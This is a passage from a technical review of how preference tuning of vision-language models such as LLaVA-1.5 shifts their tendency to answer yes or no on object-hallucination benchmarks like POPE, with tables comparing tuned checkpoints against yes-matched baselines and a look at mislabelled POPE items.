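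In a made-up example, a photograph shows a kitchen without a microwave. The better caption is "The kitchen has an oven, a sink and a bowl" and the worse one is "The kitchen has an oven, a sink and a microwave." A caption's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the identical words before the last one cancel out when the two captions are compared. If each object is one token, the tuning step raises the score of "bowl" and lowers the score of "microwave" by the same amount. It doesn't directly change the score of any other word, including "Yes" and "No."

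But the step changes weights that the model also uses for other text, and several changes would lower the loss on this pair. The model could get better at detecting that the photograph has no microwave. It could become less likely to produce "microwave" after "an oven, a sink and a", whatever the photograph shows. It could also become less likely to name any object it is unsure of. The loss does not favour the first change over the other two, and the third could lower the yes/no margin on every POPE question, including those about objects that are present.

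The better caption often leaves out the false object. If it ends at "an oven and a sink", training on that pair makes the model more likely to end the list early, and a model trained on thousands of such pairs may learn to name fewer things.

For the question "Is there a microwave in the image?", suppose the better reply is "No, there is no microwave" and the worse reply is "Yes, there is a microwave." The replies differ from the first word, where the training step raises the score of "No" and lowers that of "Yes" by equal amounts. This changes the yes/no margin that POPE depends on. Once the first word is fixed, the model is nearly certain of the rest of each reply, so the push on those later tokens is close to zero.

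If half of the yes/no pairs prefer "Yes", pushes that ignore the image cancel out. Otherwise they add up. Suppose training could do nothing but add a constant s to the yes/no margin, and a share q of the pairs prefer "Yes". The average loss is then lowest at:

```
s = ln( q / (1 - q) ) / β
```

If β = 0.1, the value Zhao and colleagues used for LLaVA-1.5, and "Yes" is the preferred answer in 40% of pairs, then s is about −4. That would lower a 90% probability of yes to 13%. In real training, the model also learns from the images, and training usually stops long before this point (Zhao and colleagues went through their data once). The formula therefore indicates the direction of the shift but not its size.

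### Whether caption training reaches yes/no answers

In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on pairs much like the made-up captions. They blanked out one object in a photograph and had the model describe the result ten times. They kept the image if at least five descriptions still mentioned the missing object. They then built pairs of descriptions that begin identically and diverge at one sentence, which is accurate in one description and names an absent object in the other.

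After DPO on these pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned the missing object in 18.8% of its descriptions of about 800 test images, down from 68.6%. When asked directly whether the object was visible, it said yes 28.1% of the time, down from 52.2%. So training on descriptions can change yes/no answers. The test doesn't show which kind of change occurred, because all its questions were about missing objects, and a model that always said "no" would get a perfect score.

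### What the preference data contain

HA-DPO's training data began with 2,000 images, each with an original and a corrected description. Rewriting each description three times gave 6,000 pairs. GPT-4 also turned the descriptions into about 10,000 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, so question-answer pairs make up more than 60% of the roughly 16,000 pairs. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many are yes/no questions or how often the right answer is yes. The errors in the descriptions are often invented details, so "No" may well be the right answer more often than "Yes", but this is a guess.

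The corrections may also teach the model to leave out real objects. In one example, about a group of skiers, GPT-4 labelled the sentences on trees and a blue sky as hallucinations because the image's annotations mentioned neither. The corrected description leaves both out. Zhao and colleagues checked about 250 sentences and found that GPT-4 judged 88.3% correctly from the annotations alone and 95.8% after people had added missing facts. They describe adding these facts for their evaluation, not for the training data. Some of the "worse" descriptions that the model is trained to avoid are therefore probably true.

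The other methods also choose the preferred reply in ways that can favour saying less. A reply that makes fewer claims gives RLAIF-V's judge fewer to reject. CHAIR-DPO can choose a caption that names one real object and misses nine others, because the caption's CHAIRi is zero. LLaVA-RLHF's crowdworkers put accuracy before helpfulness. CSR's scoring does not obviously favour short replies, but its preferred replies tend to be shorter.

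*VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) compares the lengths of better and worse replies in several datasets, including POVID, for which GPT-4V wrote the worse replies. The table's third column is calculated from the paper's figures, and the last column gives Lee's caption lengths for the tuned models. The base model's captions average 89.7 words.

| Dataset | Worse reply is longer (% of pairs) | Better reply's length minus worse reply's (tokens) | Words per caption after tuning |
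|---|---|---|---|
| CSR | 62 | −9 | 75.1 |
| HA-DPO | 59 | −6 | 83.5 |
| POVID | 76 | −3 | 96.9 |
| RLAIF-V | 55 | 0 | 93.4 |

The two datasets with the largest gaps produced the two models with shorter captions, as we would expect if DPO picks up length as a cue. POVID doesn't fit as well, since its better replies are slightly shorter and its model writes the longest captions. We can't establish the cause from four datasets that differ in many other ways.

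Balancing the yes/no answers doesn't seem to be enough to prevent a shift. Wadhawan and colleagues built 30,000 preference pairs by having GPT-4o insert one error into a correct reply, and they made "yes" the correct answer to half of the yes/no questions. They tested the tuned models on NaturalBench, which asks the same question about two images that call for different answers. The models leaned toward "yes" before tuning but said "no" more often than "yes" afterward, most clearly the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

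Wadhawan and colleagues attribute this to better perception and reasoning. That may be part of the reason, since this model's NaturalBench score rose from 14.9 to 18.2. But better perception should bring the answers closer to an even split, and they went past it. The remaining pairs, on colours, counts, positions and whole scenes, may have made the models less likely to say yes in general.

### Fewer objects in the captions

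Lee's captioning experiments show this reluctance more directly. All four tuned checkpoints of LLaVA-1.5-7B mention fewer object types than the base model. Object recall in the table is the share of an image's labelled object types that the caption mentions.

| Model | Kinds of object per caption | Object recall | CHAIRi | CHAIRi gain reproduced by stopping early (two image sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
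| Base model | 3.2 | 80.5 | 14.4 | |
| RLAIF-V | 2.2 | 68.4 | 3.4 | 61%, 58% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 2.1 | 65.1 | 3.9 | 77%, 61% |
| CSR | 2.2 | 66.0 | 5.5 | 86%, 74% |
| HA-DPO | 2.8 | 76.2 | 12.1 | gain too small to divide |

Lee tested how much of the drop in CHAIRi the base model could achieve by ending its captions sooner. Lee added a constant to the score that the model gives the end-of-text token at each step, and increased the constant until the base model's object recall fell to the tuned model's. For RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR, this reproduced 58% to 86% of the improvement in CHAIRi without any training. At equal recall, RLAIF-V kept an advantage of 4 to 5 points, CHAIR-DPO 2 to 5 and CSR 1 to 3.

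On AMBER, stopping early accounts for only 20% of RLAIF-V's gain, and the model's coverage of objects barely dropped. This is good evidence that RLAIF-V learned something beyond saying less.

The tuned models don't stop early. Their captions are 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the base model's captions when those are shortened to the same recall. Lee also lowered the end token's score so that the tuned models wrote more. RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR recovered only 2% to 9% of their lost recall, and at least 94% of the added object mentions repeated a kind of object already named. For instance, RLAIF-V added a closing sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake to a caption that had already mentioned the people and the cake.

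The base model's captions for the same photographs name nearly half of the real objects that these three tuned models miss. However, most of the objects that only the base model names are not in the images. On a second set of 500 images, between 38% and 42% of these objects were real, compared with 73% of all the objects in the base model's captions. The tuned models are therefore somewhat selective, leaving out a larger share of the false objects than of the real ones.

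The drop in how many objects a model names in captions does not predict the drop in how often it says yes. CSR lost 14.5 points of object recall, but its yes ratio on POPE's adversarial split fell by only 0.2 points. HA-DPO lost only 4.3 points of recall, and its yes ratio fell by 2.7. The yes ratio fell by 9.3 points for RLAIF-V and 1.6 for CHAIR-DPO. HA-DPO's training data includes many question-answer pairs, which could explain why its yes ratio fell more than CSR's despite the smaller loss of recall. Nobody has tested this by retraining the model without those pairs.

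### Preferences that ignore the image

A tuned model may mention fewer false objects because it relies more on the image, or because it has learned which objects tend to be mentioned falsely. Lee distinguished these explanations by showing the models the wrong image. The text came from 500 captions by the base model, which contained 3,177 mentions of real objects and 534 of invented ones. For each mention, Lee calculated how much less probable the object's first token was under the tuned model than under the base model, given the preceding text. Lee then repeated the calculation with the same text and a photograph from a different caption.

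| Model | Change for real objects | Change for invented objects | Gap with the true image | Gap with another image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | −2.70 | −6.92 | 4.21 | 0.85 |
| CHAIR-DPO | −0.03 | −0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| CSR | +0.05 | −0.27 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| HA-DPO | −0.03 | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

(The changes are in natural logarithms, so −2.70 means that the word became about 15 times less probable.)

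When given the correct image, all four models lower the probability of invented objects more than that of real ones. For CHAIR-DPO, this gap is just as large with an unrelated image, so the words and their context are enough to produce it. For CSR and HA-DPO, the gap is slightly larger with an unrelated image. Only RLAIF-V's gap depends mostly on the image.

RLAIF-V also made real objects much less probable, which looks like a general shift against naming objects in addition to better use of the image. Some of that drop may come from style, because the captions use the base model's wording and RLAIF-V writes differently. Style is less likely to explain the gap between the two images, since the text is the same for both. However, the better use of the image did not lead to better accuracy on POPE, where adding a constant to the base model's margins reproduced RLAIF-V's accuracy.

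In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in DPO training itself. They trained Bunny, a model with three billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. The two versions scored about the same on MMHalBench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 0 to 6. So on this test, the model could have gained as much from the text alone as it did from ordinary DPO. This can happen whenever preferred replies differ from rejected ones in ways that are noticeable without the image, such as length, tone or the number of objects mentioned.

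Wang and colleagues also saw the probability of the better replies fall during training. The loss allows this, since m depends only on the difference between the two replies and rises as long as the worse reply's probability falls further. Their method, mDPO, adds two terms to the loss. The first makes the better reply more likely with the original photograph than with a cropped version, and the second penalises the model if the better reply becomes less likely than it was before training. Bunny's score rose from 2.28 with DPO to 2.96 with mDPO. Without the first term it was 2.36, so that term accounts for most of the gain.

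A preference learned without regard to the image can also favor "yes". On MMHalBench questions that assume something false about the picture, Bunny scored 1.50 after ordinary DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. The DPO version often accepted the false assumption, which is closer to a bias toward "yes" than toward "no".

Yang and colleagues argue that comparing images during preference tuning can make models less likely to describe details. When a caption mentions a sink and the altered photograph still shows it, the loss makes the true word less likely along with the false ones. Wang and colleagues' results support this for Bunny, whose coverage of objects on AMBER fell from 75.6% to 67.4% with mDPO but only to 74.1% with DPO. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, coverage rose from 51.8% to 52.4% with mDPO and to 55.1% with DPO.

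### Training that makes a model say yes more often

POVID is trained with DPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B, like the other checkpoints, but its yes ratio on POPE rose by 2.6 to 4.4 points, depending on the split. The object recall of its captions didn't fall (81.4%, compared with 80.5% for the base model). DPO therefore doesn't inherently push the yes ratio up or down.

The largest recorded rise comes from a different kind of training. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* describes training LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,996 multiple-choice questions about positions, colours, counts and parts. Each question has one right answer and two wrong ones that resemble it. The loss rewards the model for scoring the right answer above the wrong ones and for giving it a high probability. Unlike DPO, this method doesn't compare the model with a frozen copy.

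On POPE's adversarial split, the yes ratio rose from 43.0% to 86.3%, averaged over three training runs. Much of this increase came from a mistake in the loss. About 97% of the positions it scored were placeholders for the image instead of words of the answer, so right and wrong answers received almost the same score. With a corrected loss that scores only the answer, the yes ratio rose only to 61.7%.

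Training on the right answers alone already gave a yes ratio of 58.8%, so the comparison with wrong answers wasn't responsible for the remaining rise. A more likely cause is that every training question asks about objects that are in the image, so the model may learn to assume that any object it is asked about is present. This explanation is untested, but the same model also became more likely to affirm true/false statements about positions. The untuned model answered "true" 74% of the time, and every tuned version except the one trained only on questions about position did so at least 92% of the time.

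Separating these causes would require training the same base model several times with the same loss, changing only the share of yes/no pairs that prefer "Yes", and then repeating the runs without any yes/no pairs. If the yes ratio still fell without them, descriptions alone would be enough to cause the shift.

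## What happened to POPE scores after preference tuning

Most of the preference-tuned models in published POPE tests answer "no" more often than their base models. Accuracy changes range from a gain of 35 points to a loss of 5.6 points, and much of that variation depends on how often the base model answered "yes".

### HA-DPO on models that said yes too often

The largest gains came in 2023, when Zhao and colleagues applied HA-DPO to three models, including a version of MiniGPT-4 that answered yes to nearly every question. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and the yes ratio.

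| Model | Split | Yes ratio | Accuracy | F1 | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Random | 98.7 → 42.2 | 51.1 → 86.1 | 67.1 → 85.0 | 99.8 → 78.3 | 97.5 → 6.1 |
| | Popular | 98.1 → 48.8 | 51.5 → 79.5 | 67.7 → 79.3 | 99.5 → 78.3 | 96.6 → 19.3 |
| | Adversarial | 98.4 → 52.7 | 51.3 → 75.7 | 67.2 → 76.3 | 99.7 → 78.3 | 97.1 → 27.0 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | Random | 55.2 → 46.2 | 88.7 → 89.8 | 89.3 → 89.4 | 93.9 → 86.1 | 16.5 → 6.4 |
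| | Popular | 62.6 → 50.0 | 81.4 → 85.8 | 83.4 → 85.8 | 93.9 → 85.8 | 31.2 → 14.3 |
| | Adversarial | 69.4 → 55.4 | 74.5 → 80.7 | 78.6 → 81.7 | 93.9 → 86.1 | 44.9 → 24.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Random | 51.1 → 47.1 | 89.6 → 90.5 | 89.7 → 90.3 | 90.7 → 87.7 | 11.5 → 6.6 |
| | Popular | 54.5 → 49.8 | 86.2 → 87.9 | 86.8 → 87.8 | 90.7 → 87.7 | 18.3 → 11.9 |
| | Adversarial | 60.9 → 56.2 | 79.8 → 81.5 | 81.8 → 82.5 | 90.7 → 87.7 | 31.1 → 24.7 |

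Accuracy and F1 rose in all nine rows, and the yes ratio and recall fell in all nine. Base models that answered yes more often gained more accuracy. MiniGPT-4 gained 24 to 35 points, InstructBLIP 1 to 6, and LLaVA-1.5 1 to 2.

Without the saved margins, we can only estimate how much of this a higher threshold would have achieved. The next table gives two estimates of the base model's accuracy at the tuned model's yes ratio. The first assumes the margins for present and absent objects are equally spread out. The second assumes the margins for present objects are 1.5 times as spread out as those for absent objects, as they seem to be for LLaVA-1.5-7B in Lee's runs.

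| Model and split | Base model | Threshold moved, equal spread | Threshold moved, wider spread for present objects | HA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, random | 51.1 | 67 | 83 | 86.1 |
| MiniGPT-4, adversarial | 51.3 | 66 | 80 | 75.7 |
| InstructBLIP-13B, random | 88.7 | 89.1 | 90.8 | 89.8 |
| InstructBLIP-13B, adversarial | 74.5 | 79.5 | 82.1 | 80.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, random | 89.6 | 89.4 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
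| LLaVA-1.5-7B, adversarial | 79.8 | 81.1 | 81.9 | 81.5 |

On the adversarial split, LLaVA-1.5's d' rose only from 1.81 to 1.84. Even assuming equal spreads, the shift in the yes/no threshold accounts for about 1.3 points of LLaVA-1.5's 1.7-point accuracy gain and 5.0 points of InstructBLIP's 6.2-point gain. Assuming the wider spread, moving the threshold alone would have improved accuracy slightly more than the training did. The best evidence that HA-DPO improved recognition is LLaVA-1.5's result on the random split, which exceeds both estimates of what moving the threshold alone would achieve. It exceeds the higher estimate by 0.4 points, or about 12 answers in 3,000.

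The estimates for MiniGPT-4 are too far apart to be very useful. On the random split, the base model answered "no" to 40 of 3,000 questions, and 37 of those answers were right. It evidently had some ability to tell absent objects from present ones, but the estimate of its recall is based on only three misses. The 35-point gain that Zhao and colleagues report in their abstract could therefore come mostly from better recognition or almost entirely from a change in the threshold for answering "yes".

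Their other tests make a large improvement in recognition less likely. They had GPT-4 check every sentence in the models' descriptions of 200 images. The share of sentences with a hallucination fell from 47.3% to 44.4% for MiniGPT-4, from 51.2% to 49.1% for InstructBLIP, and from 36.7% to 34.0% for LLaVA-1.5. The drops are similar, although MiniGPT-4's gain in accuracy on POPE's random split was more than thirty times that of the other two models. Describing a picture is a different task from answering yes or no, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

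Results on MME, another yes/no benchmark, follow the POPE pattern more closely. MiniGPT-4's perception score rose from 734 to 1,092 and InstructBLIP's from 1,345 to 1,416, while LLaVA-1.5's fell from 1,511 to 1,503. The MME gains only weakly support the POPE result, because a model that answers yes too often can improve on both tests by answering yes less often.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the drop in recall doesn't indicate a worse model, because a model that always answers yes has nearly perfect recall and an accuracy of about 50%. They recommend accuracy and F1 as the overall measures. They are right that recall alone can't rank two models. But LLaVA-1.5 missed 45 more of the 1,500 objects that were present after tuning, and accuracy and F1 also depend on how readily a model answers yes.

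### Four tuned models compared with a yes-matched base

Lee had access to the models and could replace these estimates with a measurement. The November 2026 paper compares four public checkpoints of LLaVA-1.5-7B with a yes-matched base (the base model adjusted to answer "yes" as often as the tuned model). In these runs, the base model was already biased toward "no".

| Checkpoint | Split | Yes ratio | Accuracy | Accuracy minus that of the yes-matched base (95% interval) | Same answer as the yes-matched base |
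|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | Random | 40.6 → 33.5 | 88.4 → 82.8 | −0.12 (−0.53 to 0.24) | 96.9% |
| | Popular | 41.8 → 34.0 | 87.2 → 82.3 | −0.20 (−0.59 to 0.25) | 96.8% |
| | Adversarial | 43.9 → 34.6 | 85.1 → 81.7 | −0.17 (−0.65 to 0.42) | 96.5% |
| CHAIR-DPO | Random | 40.6 → 39.4 | 88.4 → 87.7 | 0.11 (−0.21 to 0.53) | 98.8% |
| | Popular | 41.8 → 40.3 | 87.2 → 86.8 | 0.34 (0.01 to 0.71) | 98.6% |
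| | Adversarial | 43.9 → 42.3 | 85.1 → 84.8 | 0.08 (−0.36 to 0.57) | 98.2% |
| CSR | Random | 40.6 → 40.4 | 88.4 → 88.4 | 0.16 (−0.04 to 0.41) | 99.4% |
| | Popular | 41.8 → 41.5 | 87.2 → 87.3 | 0.26 (0.03 to 0.53) | 99.4% |
| | Adversarial | 43.9 → 43.7 | 85.1 → 85.1 | 0.02 (−0.24 to 0.35) | 99.2% |
| HA-DPO | Random | 40.6 → 38.2 | 88.4 → 86.6 | −0.04 (−0.61 to 0.47) | 95.3% |
| | Popular | 41.8 → 39.2 | 87.2 → 85.7 | −0.14 (−0.68 to 0.46) | 94.9% |
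| | Adversarial | 43.9 → 41.2 | 85.1 → 83.7 | −0.79 (−1.54 to −0.01) | 94.1% |

None of the four models gained more than 0.1 points of accuracy in any split, and none differed from its yes-matched base by more than 0.79 points. The upper ends of the intervals suggest that any improvement at the tuned models' yes ratios was at most about 0.7 points, or 0.4 for RLAIF-V.

Three of the twelve intervals exclude zero, two of them in the tuned model's favour. Lee did not correct for multiple comparisons, and the two positive differences amount to about ten and eight answers out of 3,000. They could be small real improvements or chance.

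RLAIF-V changed the most. Its recall and false-alarm rate, calculated from the table, explain why the loss differs between splits:

| Split | Recall | False-alarm rate | Extra misses | False alarms avoided | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.0 → 66.3 | 2.2 → 0.7 | 190 | 22 | −5.6 | 87.2 → 79.4 |
| Popular | 79.0 → 66.3 | 4.6 → 1.7 | 190 | 43 | −4.9 | 86.1 → 78.9 |
| Adversarial | 79.0 → 66.3 | 8.8 → 2.9 | 190 | 88 | −3.4 | 84.1 → 78.4 |

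(The counts are approximate, because the published percentages are rounded.)

RLAIF-V avoided about two-thirds of the base model's false alarms in each split, but the base model gave only about 33 on the random split and 132 on the adversarial one. RLAIF-V also lost correct yes answers for the same 190 present objects in each split. Correct answers made up between 68% and 89% of the net drop in yes answers, well above the 50% at which accuracy starts to fall.

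The base model loses about as much as RLAIF-V when it answers yes equally rarely, so RLAIF-V's loss of 3 to 6 points does not show that it recognises objects less well than the base model. Lowering the threshold for answering yes should therefore recover much of RLAIF-V's accuracy, though equal accuracy at one yes ratio does not guarantee equal accuracy at another.

HA-DPO's yes ratio fell by only 2.7 points on the adversarial split, compared with 9.3 for RLAIF-V, but HA-DPO disagreed with its yes-matched base more often than RLAIF-V did, on about 177 of 3,000 questions. Exactly one of the two models was right on each of these questions, and the difference in accuracy implies that the yes-matched base was right on about 100 and HA-DPO on about 77. So HA-DPO's training changed which objects the model recognises as well as its threshold, but the changes in recognition did more harm than good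 on this split. The threshold accounts for about 0.6 of the 1.4 points of accuracy that HA-DPO lost there.

POVID's yes ratio rose. Compared with its base model, with the threshold moved to give the same yes ratio, POVID's accuracy was 0.16 points higher on the random split, 0.85 points lower on the popular split and 0.37 points lower on the adversarial split. The interval for the popular split difference runs from −1.31 to −0.45, far enough from zero that the base model was probably more accurate on that split.

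Lee also ran the models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions on which a preference for "yes" or "no" should matter little. None of the four main checkpoints differed detectably from the base model's 32.9%, and POVID was 1.3 points higher. The intervals for RLAIF-V and HA-DPO reach 1 to 3 points on either side of zero, so the test could have missed a modest change in ability.

### Why HA-DPO gained in one test and lost in another

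Zhao et al. and Lee each tested HA-DPO on the same kind of base model and got opposite results. The three figures in each cell are for the random, popular and adversarial splits.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's yes ratio | 51.1 / 54.5 / 60.9 | 40.6 / 41.8 / 43.9 |
| Base model's false-alarm rate | 11.5 / 18.3 / 31.1 | 2.2 / 4.6 / 8.8 |
| Recall lost through tuning | 3.0 / 3.0 / 3.0 | 4.2 / 4.1 / 4.1 |
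| Fall in false-alarm rate | 4.9 / 6.4 / 6.4 | 0.6 / 1.1 / 1.3 |
| Change in accuracy | +0.9 / +1.7 / +1.7 | −1.8 / −1.5 / −1.4 |

Recall fell by similar amounts, and the difference is mainly in the false alarms. In Zhao's test, the base model gave 172 false alarms on the random split, and tuning removed 73. In Lee's test, the base model gave about 33, so removing even all of them would have raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, while the loss of recall lowered it by 2.1.

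The two base models may well be the same model with different thresholds for answering yes. If we start from Lee's base model, use the wider spread for present objects, and lower the threshold until recall reaches Zhao's 90.7%, the false-alarm rates should be about 10.6%, 17.9% and 27.9%. Zhao's are 11.5%, 18.3% and 31.1%. The match is rough and depends on extrapolating a slope estimated from two points, but it is consistent with the earlier suspicion that an evaluation setting, such as the chat template, shifted all the margins.

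Later papers side with one result or the other. These are F1 scores averaged over the three splits. The averages for Zhao and for Lee are calculated:

| Source | Base model | HA-DPO | RLAIF-V | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (2023) | 86.1 | 86.9 | | |
| Fu and colleagues (2024) | 86.1 | 86.9 | | 87.0 |
| Wadhawan and colleagues (2025) | 85.9 | 83.5 | 78.9 | 86.2 |
| Lee (2026) | 85.8 | 83.6 | 78.9 | 85.8 |

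Wadhawan and colleagues ran the public checkpoints themselves and got nearly the same scores as Lee, so an error in either evaluation is unlikely. The second row comes from *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2024). Its scores for the base model and HA-DPO match Zhao's averages to one decimal place. Fu, Xie and colleagues may have reprinted those results or reproduced them with the same settings, so the match shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

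The first column of scores also shows a weakness of reporting F1 alone. The base model's average yes ratio was about 55% in Zhao's test and 42% in Lee's, but its average F1 was nearly the same (86.1 and 85.8). A reader who saw only the F1 scores could not tell whether saying "no" more often was likely to help or hurt the model.

### LLaVA-RLHF and human preferences

The published figures for LLaVA-RLHF, which was trained on crowdworkers' choices, are harder to interpret. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy and F1 for LLaVA-RLHF and LLaVA-1.5, using figures from a 2024 paper by Xing and colleagues. The other columns follow from those two scores.

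| Split | Accuracy, LLaVA-1.5 / LLaVA-RLHF | Yes ratio | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.3 / 85.9 | 39.5 / 37.7 | 72.8 / 73.6 | 6.2 / 1.8 |
| Popular | 81.9 / 83.9 | 40.9 / 39.7 | 72.8 / 73.6 | 9.0 / 5.8 |
| Adversarial | 79.0 / 82.6 | 43.8 / 41.0 | 72.8 / 73.6 | 14.8 / 8.4 |

LLaVA-RLHF answers yes less often and produces fewer false positives, yet it correctly identifies slightly more of the objects that are present. These changes appear desirable, and a higher threshold for answering yes couldn't produce all of them, because raising the threshold never increases recall.

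The baseline is suspect, however. Its figures for the random split nearly match those Yin and colleagues got by sampling LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers, and in their tests sampling was 3.5 points less accurate than greedy decoding. If the baseline here used sampling and LLaVA-RLHF did not, much of the gain would come from the difference in decoding. Lee's base model, which was forced to answer yes or no, was more accurate than LLaVA-RLHF on every split.

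The comparison also has the wrong base model, since LLaVA-RLHF started from LLaVA-SFT+ and not from LLaVA-1.5.

Zhao and colleagues report accuracies of 84.8%, 83.9% and 82.3% for LLaVA-RLHF, with F1 scores of 83.3, 81.8 and 80.5. These imply recalls of about 76%, 72% and 73%. Recall should be the same in all three splits, and the differences are too large to be rounding, so the three results may come from different models or runs. When Wadhawan and colleagues ran the public checkpoints, the average F1 was 79.8 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 81.7 for the 13-billion one. The LLaVA-1.5 models of the same sizes scored 85.9 and 86.0.

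*DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of the human preference data because it compares the tuned model with its own base model. LLaVA-1.5-7B's average F1 on POPE fell from 85.8 to 84.4 after DPO training on the 10,000 human comparisons collected for LLaVA-RLHF. This result doesn't measure the effect of the reinforcement learning that produced LLaVA-RLHF.

### Reading a fall in F1 without a yes ratio

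Qiu and colleagues found lower POPE scores after ordinary DPO on every base model and dataset they tried, but they report only F1, which can fall because of a change in accuracy or in the yes ratio. If the base model's accuracy is 87%, a fall in F1 from 85.8 to 84.3 could mean that accuracy dropped to 85.6% while the yes ratio stayed the same, or that accuracy stayed at 87% while the yes ratio dropped from about 42% to 33%.

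Their results on AMBER's yes/no questions offer a clue, because AMBER's F1 reportedly favours "no" answers while POPE's favours "yes". In this table, BPO and VLFeedback are collections of preference pairs made with AI models.

| Base model | Preference data | POPE F1 | AMBER F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | BPO | 85.8 → 84.3 | 74.7 → 83.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLFeedback | 85.8 → 84.6 | 74.7 → 84.6 |
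| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-RLHF's human comparisons | 85.8 → 84.4 | 74.7 → 86.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | BPO | 86.9 → 86.0 | 88.6 → 85.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | BPO | 87.2 → 86.1 | 90.6 → 91.9 |

In four of the five rows, the POPE and AMBER scores moved in opposite directions, as they would if the model had become more reluctant to say yes. This evidence is indirect because AMBER uses different images and its questions cover more than whether objects are present. The 13-billion-parameter model scored lower on both tests after tuning, which needs another explanation.

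Qiu and colleagues blame DPO's overfitting to pairs in which one reply is obviously worse. Their remedy, which gives such pairs less weight, brought LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on BPO data back to an F1 of 85.9. It did not help the other two base models, whose F1 scores were 86.0 and 86.1 without the remedy and 85.6 and 86.0 with it. Overfitting to easy pairs therefore explains at most one of the three cases on POPE.

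F1 can also rise after preference tuning. Fu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on preference pairs aimed at three causes of hallucination: distraction by unimportant parts of the image, long replies, and prompts that contradict the picture. Its F1 rose from 86.1 to 86.8 on POPE and from 74.5 to 84.1 on AMBER. A rise on both tests is better evidence of improved recognition than a rise on one, but it isn't proof, because a model that starts out biased toward "yes" can gain on both by moving its answer threshold toward the middle.

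### Better perception or a new lean on NaturalBench

Wadhawan and colleagues say better perception and reasoning explain why their tuned models, called VaPR, shifted from leaning toward "yes" to leaning toward "no" on NaturalBench. Their main evidence is that NaturalBench scores rose for all six models, most for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

| Base model | NaturalBench score | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|
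| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12.7 → 14.5 | 85.9 → 85.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 14.9 → 18.2 | 86.0 → 86.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 24.3 → 25.7 | 86.5 → 88.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 30.8 → 32.5 | 87.3 → 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25.4 → 26.3 | 86.3 → 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.0 → 32.8 | 86.3 → 86.9 |

The low NaturalBench scores suggest that they count a group of two images and two questions as correct only if all four answers are right. A model that always says yes would score zero, so the test seems safe from a yes-lean. It is not safe from a change in the lean, as a simple model shows. Suppose that every question is a yes/no question, that two of the four right answers are yes, and that the model's errors are independent. Then:

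```
group score = H² · (1 - F)²
```

A hypothetical model with equal spreads and a d' of 0.8 answers yes to 66% of the questions at a criterion of −0.45. Its recall is 80.2%, its false-alarm rate is 52.0% and its group score is 14.8%. Raising the criterion until the model answers yes to 46% of the questions lowers recall to 61.8% and the false-alarm rate to 30.9%, but raises the group score to 18.3%.

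This is almost exactly the larger LLaVA-1.5's rise from 14.9 to 18.2, and the made-up model also goes from favouring yes to slightly favouring no, without getting any better at recognising objects. Real errors within a group are not independent, so the calculation shows only that the threshold could have caused the gain.

Other results are evidence that perception did improve. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 33.8% to 35.6% on MMStar, the multiple-choice test that Lee also used, and from 68.2% to 68.7% on SEED-Bench, another multiple-choice test. Wadhawan and colleagues found both gains statistically significant, and a reluctance to say yes can't easily produce them. They also trained the same base model on the better replies alone. Its NaturalBench score fell to 13.7 and its POPE F1 to 83.9, so the gains depended on comparing better replies with worse ones, not just on extra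 practice with the same questions.

VaPR probably improved perception somewhat and also made the models less inclined to answer yes. The size of each effect on NaturalBench is unknown. Shifting the untuned 13-billion-parameter model to the same yes ratio as the tuned one would separate them. If the untuned model then scored well below 18.2, the remaining difference would be evidence of better recognition.

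## Corrected and paired tests that can replace or check POPE

A yes-matched comparison still relies on POPE's questions and labels. If the labels are wrong, a tuned model can lose points for correctly answering "no". If nearly every model scores well, a real improvement may be too small to detect. Other tests each fix one or two of these problems.

### Wrong labels

Neuhaus and Hein had two people check every object that POPE's questions name in the 500 COCO photographs. The checkers agreed on whether each object was visible, not visible or ambiguous.

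| POPE's label | Split | Label right | Label wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | All three | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No | Random | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No | Popular | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No | Adversarial | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |

RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, reverses the wrong labels and leaves out ambiguous questions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Most of the wrong "yes" labels come from similar objects, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. The wrong "no" labels come from things the COCO labellers overlooked, such as a person behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw.

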